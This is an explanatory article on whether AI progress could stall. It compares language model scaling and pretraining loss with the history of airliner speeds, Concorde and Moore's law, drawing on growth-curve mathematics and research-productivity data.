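# Could AI progress stall? Diminishing returns, complexity and the record of earlier technologies

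## What it means for a technology to stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or answering questions. The leading systems of the 2020s are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. These models improved quickly up to 2026, and it matters whether the improvement can last. Engineers and economists have asked the same question about aircraft, computer chips, medicines and power stations, and the answer has differed by technology.

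A technology stalls, or reaches a plateau, when some measure of its performance improves for a long period at a small fraction of its earlier pace. People who expect this of AI usually argue that each gain takes more resources than the last, or that the systems and the knowledge behind them are growing too complex to improve. Either could be true of a technology that keeps improving. People often confuse three claims that need separate evidence: that progress gets harder, that it slows, and that it approaches a limit.

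The simplest forecast is that the trend will continue because it has held so far. Against this, the simplest reply is that nothing grows exponentially forever, so this trend will end too. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that reply but objects that it leaves open when the trend will end. In one of his examples, United Nations demographers kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling.

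Alexander also gives a more careful version of the first answer, known as Lindy's law, under which a forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind a trend should guess that it will last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend of age *a* has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of surviving another *t* years. If the rapid growth of language models began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance of its ending within two more years was 2/9, or 22 percent. That figure depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began in 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, the chance drops to 12.5 percent. The rule is also meant only for forecasters who know nothing about the underlying process. Someone forecasting an epidemic can do better, because the number of people who can still be infected limits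 the number of cases.

### The shapes that growth can take

Seven terms recur in arguments about stalls. In the formulas below, *t* is time, *x* is an input such as money or computing power, *n* is the number of units a producer has made so far, *r* is a growth rate and *K* is a ceiling.

| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | A quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period | y = y₀ · e^(rt) |
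| Power law | Multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor | y = a · x^b |
| Diminishing returns | Each further unit of input adds less than the one before | y = f(x), with f′ > 0 and f″ < 0 |
| Asymptote | A value that a curve approaches ever more closely and never passes | y = K · (1 − e^(−rt)), with asymptote K |
| S-curve (logistic curve) | Growth that looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint t₀ and levels off at a ceiling | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) |
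| Plateau | A long period of improvement at a small fraction of the earlier pace | later growth rate ≪ earlier growth rate |
| Experience curve (Wright's law) | Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles | c = c₁ · n^(−b) |

Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with an asymptote. If output follows a power law with an exponent of one half, so that it equals the square root of input, the first 100 units of input yield 10 units of output and the next 100 yield only about 4. Returns diminish from the start, but output has no ceiling. An output of 20 takes 400 units of input, and an output of 1,000 takes a million. Continued progress then depends on whether someone can and will supply the input.

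The experience curve has the same property. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an exponent *b* of about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold and cost is about 11 percent of its original level. An industry whose output grows exponentially doubles its cumulative production at a steady rate, so its costs fall exponentially over time. A factory that makes the same number of units every year needs one year for its first doubling, two for the next and four for the one after that. Its costs therefore fall more and more slowly, even though each doubling still cuts them by 20 percent.

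S-curves raise a different difficulty, because in their early stages they look almost the same as exponential growth. A quantity that follows an S-curve grows at the rate *r* · (1 − *y*/*K*), which is very close to *r* while *y* is tiny compared with the ceiling *K*. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) states as a general rule that a population's logistic growth is well approximated by exponential growth while the population is far below its ceiling. The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two logistic curves that have the same starting point and initial rate.

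| Year | Doubling, no ceiling | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year 3, the unlimited quantity is 8 and the one with a ceiling of 100 is 7.5, a gap that a measurement error of 10 percent would hide. By year 7 they are 128 and 56. The gap is now obvious, but the slower curve has already passed its midpoint. A forecaster with only the first three years of data can fit any of the three curves, but their predictions for year 10 are very different.

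Real data can be harder still, since growth need not follow either formula. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. A power law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On the second chart, exponential growth bends upward and a process nearing saturation bends downward. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) applied this test to infection counts from the pandemic's first months. For the Netherlands, a power law fit the early spread much better than a logistic curve did. The logistic curve looked like a good fit at first glance but matched the data well only near saturation. In China, too, the logistic fit improved as the outbreak neared its end.

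### Why harder progress need not be slower progress

Growth economists have a piece of accounting that separates difficulty from speed. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write it as

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

or, in symbols, (dA/dt)/A = α · S. Here A is the level of performance, S is the research effort and α is research productivity, the percentage improvement that one researcher produces in a year.

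A field might have 1,000 researchers who improve a product by 10 percent a year. If the easy ideas run out over the next ten years and each researcher achieves half as much, the field will need 2,000 researchers to keep up that rate. Someone who looked only at the product would not notice the change. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern of falling research productivity and rising effort in computer chips, crops and medicine.

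If the number of researchers stays at 1,000 while their productivity keeps falling, the outcome depends on how it falls. If productivity halves every decade, regardless of how much the product has improved, annual growth drops from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, and performance approaches an asymptote at about 4.2 times its starting level. If productivity instead halves each time performance doubles, the product gains the same absolute amount every year, a tenth of its original level. Its growth rate falls to 5 percent after ten years and 2.5 percent after thirty, which many people would call a plateau, but performance keeps rising without a ceiling for as long as the researchers keep working.

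Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so steeply because research effort rose so steeply, since each discovery makes the next one harder. If so, a field that hired fewer researchers would use up its ideas more slowly.

The result also depends partly on the convention of measuring improvement in percentages. Under this convention, a team that adds the same absolute amount every year has falling productivity by definition. The economists acknowledge this and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The convention is reasonable for a technology whose users care about percentage gains, as chip buyers mostly do. It needs more scrutiny where the scale of measurement is itself a matter of choice, as it is in AI.

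### What brings progress to a halt

A technology can stall for at least four reasons. The most permanent is a physical or mathematical limit. For example, no heat engine can turn more of its heat into work than thermodynamics allows, however much is spent on improving it.

Progress can also stop well short of any such limit because the next gain costs more than anyone will pay. This kind of stall is reversible, at least in principle, if someone finds a cheaper method or a buyer becomes willing to pay more.

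Complexity can slow progress when the parts of a design affect one another. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere, and a machine with 100 parts has 4,950. If changing one part forces changes in many others, engineers spend more and more of their time repairing the side effects of their own improvements. They can often limit this problem by dividing the system into modules that have little effect on one another. Complexity may also slow progress by requiring newcomers to learn more before they can contribute.

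Finally, the inputs may stop growing. As the accounting above shows, steady growth requires rising effort when productivity is falling, so a shortage of researchers, money, data or electricity will slow progress even if every physical limit is far away.

In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence named two of these causes. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credited the main advances of the previous five years to scaling, or using ever more data and computing power. It judged that this approach was running short of new high-quality data and that the computing cost too much. But it expected the next phase of progress to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

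A halt that governments or companies choose is different from one caused by diminishing returns. Two weeks after the Stanford panel reported, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers adopt a shared measure of progress to inform safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, summarizing the proposal as a commitment by each developer not to cross certain limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. If developers kept to such limits, charts of AI progress might go flat for a while. A forecaster would be wrong to read this as diminishing returns, because AI might have gone further without the limits.

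### How language models are made and measured

Whether a technology has stalled depends on what one measures. An aircraft maker can leave cruising speed unchanged for decades and still lower costs by cutting the fuel needed per seat. The same problem arises, less familiarly, with language models, because developers build them in two stages and different measures reflect progress in different stages.

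In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The standard measure of success is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 50 percent, the loss for this word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69; if it is 10 percent, about 2.3. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

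The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training rewards successful attempts, which makes the behavior that produced them more likely. Raschka roughly distinguishes pretraining, which gives a model its knowledge, from later training, which lets the model access it. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this second stage.

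Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure what a finished model can do. A benchmark scored in percent has a maximum of 100, so scores flatten once models answer nearly everything correctly, even if the models keep improving. A single benchmark is therefore a poor way to detect a stall, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

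A model's pretraining loss and its overall capability score can diverge sharply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137, according to figures from Kaplan in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by 凤凰网科技.

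Over a longer period, anyone who followed only one of the curves could have been misled. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Measured by pretraining loss, OpenAI was on a plateau while its models were getting much better at their work. The plateau was also temporary. Cotra and Denain found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that from early 2026 the loss fell about seven times faster than it had from 2022 through 2025.

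## Why airliners stopped getting faster

A Boeing 787 cruises at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. In the four decades before the 707, airliners' cruising speed grew more than fivefold. The table gives approximate figures for typical versions of each aircraft.

| Entered service | Airliner | Top speed (mph) | Cruising speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Junkers F 13 | 105 | 100 |
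| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | 130 | 105 |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 230 | 205 |
| 1946 | Lockheed Constellation | 340 | 310 |
| 1953 | Douglas DC-7 | 405 | 360 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 625 | 550 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 600 | 555 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 1,470 | 1,340 |
| 1995 | Boeing 777 | 590 | 555 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 595 | 560 |

Many passengers today fly more slowly than this because the smaller jets on shorter routes cruise at about 515 mph. The journalist David Koenig puts the cruising speed of current airliners at about 500 mph or slightly more.

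Airliner cruising speed grew by about 4.5 percent a year from 1919 to 1960, doubling every 16 years. A forecaster in 1960 who extended that trend to 2000 would have predicted an airliner that cruises at 3,450 mph, more than five times the speed of sound. A more cautious forecaster, who expected speed to rise by the same number of miles per hour each year instead of the same percentage, would have predicted 1,035 mph, which is still supersonic. Neither would have seen a slowdown in the data, because speed grew by nearly 5 percent a year between the Constellation and the 707, slightly faster than the long-run average.

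### Drag near the speed of sound

At cruising altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound, so a 787 at 560 mph flies at Mach 0.85. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so at around Mach 0.8 some of that air is already moving faster than sound. The pocket of supersonic air ends in a shock wave, a sudden jump in pressure that turns useful energy into heat and can pull the airflow behind it away from the wing. The drag coefficient, which measures how much drag a shape produces at a given speed and air density, can more than double before the aircraft reaches Mach 1. Swept-back wings, which let the 707 fly as fast as it did, delay this rise but do not prevent it.

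The drag coefficient falls again beyond Mach 1, but a supersonic aircraft still has a lower lift-to-drag ratio (the weight it holds up per unit of drag) than a subsonic one. A 747 has a ratio of about 17. Concorde's was about 11 just below the speed of sound and about 7 at Mach 2. Dietrich Küchemann, who helped develop Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best ratio a supersonic aircraft can reach, 4(M + 3)/M, where M is the Mach number. It gives 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3, and approaches 4 at very high speeds.

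The Breguet range equation converts this penalty into fuel:

R = (V/c) · (L/D) · ln(W₀/W₁)

Here R is the distance flown, V the speed, and L/D the lift-to-drag ratio. The engine's fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weight at the start and end of the cruise, and the difference between them is the fuel burned. The table applies the equation to a 3,500-mile cruise, roughly the distance from London to New York, using rounded values for Concorde and an early 747.

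| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V (mph) | 1,340 | 555 |
| Fuel consumption, c (per hour) | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.1 | 17 |
| Fuel burned per kg of landing weight (kg) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Landing weight (tonnes) | 105 | 220 |
| Fuel burned (tonnes) | 58 | 60 |
| Seats | 100 | 360 |
| Fuel per seat (kg) | 580 | 170 |

The two aircraft burn almost the same amount of fuel, but the 747 carries more than three times as many people. About half the gap in fuel per passenger comes from the physics of cruising, since Concorde needs twice as much fuel as the 747 for each kilogram it lands with. The rest comes from Concorde's much greater weight per seat. The estimate leaves out takeoff and climb and depends on how many seats an airline fits. Fuel figures for full aircraft show a slightly smaller gap, a factor of about three, with Concorde at 15.8 passenger-miles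 per gallon and the 747 at 46.4.

The price of fuel determines whether that factor is ruinous. A British government committee concluded in the 1950s that a supersonic airliner could be as economical as existing jets, because a faster aircraft makes more trips in a day. That argument held only while fuel was a small part of an airline's costs.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed by treaty in 1962 to build Concorde, then estimated to cost £70 million. By 1976 they had spent between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion. When the first prototype flew in 1969, 16 airlines held options on 74 aircraft, and advertisements predicted a market for 350 by 1980. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on the same day in January 1973, and most of the others followed by June, months before the oil crisis made Concorde's high fuel consumption a much bigger problem. Only the two national airlines, British Airways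 and Air France, bought it. The manufacturers built 20, of which 14 entered airline service.

Some officials had foreseen this. In 1962 the British Treasury expected no financial return, and an independent committee judged a direct economic gain unlikely. The committee still thought the project worth considering, because other countries were going supersonic and Britain might be shut out of the market.

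Noise then ruled out most of the possible routes. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil flights above Mach 1 over the country without special permission. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, the agency acted because researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, not because it wanted to limit speed itself. India and Malaysia also refused supersonic overflights, and Concorde had to do its supersonic flying over oceans.

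Concorde carried passengers from January 1976 to October 2003 and cut the flight from London to New York to about three and a half hours. In 1997 a round trip on that route cost about $8,000, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. Most flights were half-empty, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). By the mid-1980s Concorde made money on the busiest Atlantic routes, but far too little to repay its development costs. British Airways and Air France retired their fleets in 2003, after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000 and air travel slumped following the attacks of September 11, 2001.

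Airliners stopped getting faster even though engineers could build faster aircraft. Concorde's designers limited it to about Mach 2 because they wanted to use aluminum, which softens at the temperatures that higher speeds produce. The US Air Force's SR-71, built largely of titanium, flew above Mach 3 from the 1960s. Boeing was designing the 2707, an airliner meant to fly faster than Concorde, when the US government cut its funding in 1971.

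Boeing later offered airlines a much smaller increase in speed. Its Sonic Cruiser, announced in 2001, would have flown at Mach 0.95 or slightly more, saving about 40 minutes across the Atlantic. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the project in 2002 and developed the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20 percent less fuel than the 767 it replaced.

### Supersonic flight in 2026

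No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired, but the United States may soon relax its ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and the agency published its proposal in the summer of 2026. An operator would have to show that the pressure from its sonic booms never exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, compared with about 1.9 for Concorde. The FAA has until June 2027 to complete the noise standards.

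Boom Supersonic, a Colorado start-up, is the company closest to using such a rule. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde. Over land it would slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3, still 30 to 50 percent faster than a 787. At those speeds, in suitable conditions, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. National Geographic reports that Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, has exceeded the speed of sound six times without an audible boom. NASA's experimental X-59, which first went supersonic in 2026, has a long nose and an unusual shape that reduce the boom to what witnesses described as a quiet thump.

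Boom Supersonic's airliner is late. The company's *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft* scheduled roll-out for 2025, the first flight for 2026 and passengers by 2029. Boom first fired the core of a prototype engine in November 2026, and it has yet to develop the complete engine and get it certified (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). National Geographic gives 2030 as the target for the first commercial flight. Scott Kirby, chief executive of United, one of the first customers, said of the 2029 date that "it's going to take longer," according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026).

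Boom is also selling a version of the engine core as a gas turbine to power AI data centers. According to the magazine Aerospace America, it has $1.2 billion in turbine orders, and its founder said the profits would pay for the airliner. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, from customers including American Airlines, United and Japan Airlines. All three held options on Concorde and canceled them. Quieter flight would open more routes, but Overture will still use more fuel per seat than a subsonic jet, so it needs enough passengers who will pay for the time saved.

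### What went on improving

While airliners' speed stayed the same, engineers worked on the other terms in the Breguet equation. A full 707 achieved about 33 passenger-miles per gallon, a full 747 about 46, and a 787 roughly 95. Fuel efficiency has thus improved by about 2 percent a year since 1958. Much of the gain came from engines with large fans, which push a lot of air backward fairly slowly and so need less fuel for the same thrust. Concorde's designers had rejected such engines because their width would have caused too much drag at Mach 2. Some of the later savings were possible only because airliners stayed below the speed of sound.

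Flying also became cheaper. US airlines' revenue per passenger-mile, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1978 and 2019. Safety improved most of all. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by more than 7 percent a year, faster than airliner speeds had risen before 1958.

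### What a sound barrier for AI would look like

Near Mach 1, the relation between fuel use and speed changes within a narrow range of speeds. A sound barrier for AI would be a level of ability beyond which a tenfold increase in computing suddenly improved ability much less than the previous tenfold increase had. Rising costs alone would not amount to such a barrier, since costs also rise along a smooth power law. One candidate for a barrier is the boundary between tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as many programming problems, and tasks whose results take an expert months to judge. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so progress could become much more expensive past that boundary. This is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that costs jump there.

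The comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Engineers understood drag near the speed of sound before the 707 flew, so a forecaster in 1960 who combined the physics with the price of fuel could have predicted future speeds better than the trend line did. AI has no comparable theory that places a threshold at a particular level of ability. The lack of one makes a sudden stall harder to predict, but it is not evidence that a stall is coming. The airliner record still shows that fast recent progress cannot rule one out.

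The other difference is what buyers will pay for. Concorde saved a passenger about half a day at most, and few people valued that at thousands of dollars. A model that can solve a problem no cheaper model can, for example in drug development, may be worth far more than a modest premium. AI developers might then keep paying for improvements well past the point where airlines stopped paying for speed.

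A closer parallel is that progress moved to other measures. OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss barely changed, much as airliners became cheaper and safer while their speed stayed constant. How reassuring this is depends on which measure stalls. If the ability to solve harder problems leveled off, cheaper and more reliable models would not make up for it, just as lower fares do not shorten a flight. Such models could still have a large effect on society. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, nearly all at roughly the speed of a 707.

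## How chips kept improving at rising cost

The clock speed of computer processors, which sets how many steps they take each second, also levelled off. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2004 had a clock about 240 times faster than its 1985 counterpart, but over the next twenty years the fastest clock speed rose only about another 60 percent. Chips are still the usual example of a technology that never stopped improving, because people mostly judge them by the number of transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do the computing.

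Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not cover speed or price. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. That means growth of 41 percent a year, or 35 percent at the continuously compounded rates that economists use. The number doubled 25 times in the 51 years between Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022 with 80 billion.

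### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and they did not make chips run hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided a transistor's voltages and all its lengths, including the thickness of its insulation, by the same factor κ, which keeps the electric field inside it the same. The smaller transistor then switches faster, and the chip produces no more heat per unit area.

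| Quantity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage and current | 1/κ |
| Time to switch | 1/κ |
| Power per transistor (voltage × current) | 1/κ² |
| Area per transistor | 1/κ² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 |

When the scaling factor κ is 1.4, roughly the shrink from one generation of chips to the next, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and switch 40 percent faster, and the chip uses no more power. Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by building transistors with κ equal to 5, and the transistors behaved as predicted.

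They also found an exception in how transistors turn off. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but how steeply depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Figures from Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), imply that leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by 80 millivolts. Cutting the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.2 would multiply leakage by about 300. In 1974 leakage was so low that the industry could tolerate many such increases.

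By the early 2000s, lowering the threshold voltage of transistors any further would have wasted more power through leakage than it saved. Horowitz and colleagues cite a result by the engineers Nose and Sakurai, who showed that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30 percent of the power spent on switching. Leakage in new high-performance chips had become large enough for this trade-off to matter. Lowering only the supply voltage would have made the transistors slow, so chipmakers kept it near 1 volt. At a fixed voltage, the heat produced per unit of area doubles with each generation if transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 and clock speed rises by the same factor.

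Designers had little room left because they had already raised clock speeds faster than the scaling rules allowed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, clock frequency had been doubling with each generation, and power per unit of area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s. The gate's insulation was also getting too thin. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the insulation leaked current heavily once it was less than seven atoms thick, and dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. Intel had already canceled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004.

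### The research behind each doubling

Transistor counts kept rising, but each doubling took more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

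Bloom and colleagues treat the growth in transistor counts as a steady 35 percent a year. Since growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers, an 18-fold rise in researchers with no change in growth means an 18-fold fall in productivity. Spread over 43 years, that is

ln(18) / 43 = 2.89 / 43 ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percent a year. (The published rate is 6.8 percent, because the unrounded factor is slightly above 18.) Productivity halves about every ten years at this rate. The factor depends on which spending counts. It drops to 8 if each company's research counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 under a broader definition.

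Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity in nearly every other field they examined. The table gives ranges for crops and medicine because they counted research in two ways. For crops, they counted either research on seeds alone or research on both seeds and crop protection. For medicine, they counted either all publications on a disease or only clinical trials.

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year |
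|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | +1.3% to −3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 3.5- to 14-fold | −0.6% to −5.1% |
| Breast cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 6- to 16-fold | −6.8% to −10.1% |
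| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Sales of 469 US companies | Three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% |

The decline had exceptions. For cancer, research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. About 12 percent of the 469 companies became more productive at research.

Chips look worse in this table than they should, because their research productivity fell quickly mainly as a result of the many times transistor counts doubled. Bloom and colleagues also estimated β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as a technology advances. In their formula, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of performance. For chips β is only 0.2, so each time the transistor count doubles, the industry needs 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as many researchers to keep up the pace. For the US economy as a whole β is 3.4, so each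 doubling of productivity requires more than ten times as many.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if research effort had stopped growing. After *t* years, the transistor count would have been (1 + 0.07*t*)⁵ times its starting level. After ten years it would have been 14 times as high as at the start, compared with 33 times if effort had kept growing, and by then it would have been doubling every 3.4 years. Growth would have slowed considerably, but the count would not have approached a ceiling.

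### Is the 18-fold figure right?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published the most thorough critique in 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Their main objection is that the result depends on measuring improvement in percentages. If an idea were instead counted as a fixed number of added transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. They also object that the definition of an idea changes between fields. An idea in medicine adds years of life, while an idea in agriculture raises crop yields by a percentage, even though life expectancy and crop yields have both grown roughly in a straight line.

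These complaints about the word "ideas" are fair but matter less to a forecaster. Guzey and colleagues themselves say the definition is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. That question depends only on the growth rate and the number of researchers.

They also challenge the count of researchers with an exercise in which the increase disappears. Bloom and colleagues had already calculated that excluding research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold. If the share of the remaining work devoted to packing more transistors onto processors has halved since the 1970s, the increase is 4-fold. If the most talented people left for software and the average researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, the factor falls to 1, meaning no increase. If older, more bureaucratic companies also make research twice as hard,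 it falls to 0.5. The last three figures rest on assumptions, and they call it implausible that the effort needed for a doubling really stayed constant. The exercise shows that 18 is a rough estimate. It also raises the possibility that companies got worse at research, which would be easier to fix than a shortage of ideas.

Bloom and colleagues replied that they study exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. They added that if some fields manage only linear growth despite rapidly rising research effort, exponential growth must be even harder. They asked whether anyone really believed that the number of equally able researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

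The blog Nintil recalculated the figure. Intel dominates the spending data, and its research budget grew 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Nintil therefore dropped both companies and kept only TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others, and the makers of its equipment. Their spending still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015 when divided by wages, and at least as much when adjusted for consumer prices. If transistor counts kept doubling every two years, research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year, faster than Bloom and colleagues' average. Nintil concluded that no plausible choice of companies or deflator would make productivity constant.

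Later work has mostly disputed the explanation for the decline. In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the method to companies in Germany and China and found the same decline. But Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that companies now get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, but grow less at a given rate of patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a minor tweak and a new kind of transistor can each earn one. Whatever the explanation, a chipmaker still has to spend more on research for its next doubling than it did for the last one.

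### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Discussing claims that Moore's law is slowing down, Bloom and colleagues remark that "there always seems to be such discussion!" Some of these claims came from people who understood the physics well. In 1999 researchers at Bell Labs showed that the silicon dioxide insulating a transistor's gate stops working below about 0.7 nanometers, and that chips would be close to this limit by 2012. They were right about silicon dioxide, but in 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control.

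Moore said in 2007 that his law had another 10 to 15 years. In 2012 the physicist Michio Kaku expected it to collapse within about a decade, and in 2013 Robert Colwell of the US defense research agency DARPA thought it could end as early as 2020. In a forecast published in 2016, the chip industry predicted that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. TSMC began mass-producing chips with denser transistors in 2020, 2022 and 2025.

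The pessimists were partly right, though, because growth in transistor density slowed even as the total per chip kept rising. A Pentium 4 from 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimeters of silicon, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814. The number per chip doubled every 1.9 years, but the number per square millimeter doubled only every 2.8 years. Larger chips made up the difference, and they cost more to make. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead in 2022, he meant that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance at the same price every year and a half.

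### What has improved AI chips since

Once clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. This saves energy because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, and the energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage. If halving the speed allows a 20 percent lower voltage, two slow circuits do the work of one fast circuit with 36 percent less energy.

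If 5 percent of a program's steps must run one after another, the program can never run more than 20 times faster, however many parallel circuits share the rest. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, suit parallel chips very well because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry in the result separately. AI chips such as Google's TPU also leave out much of the general-purpose machinery that an ordinary processor needs.

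Chips also got faster by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common formats for AI have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

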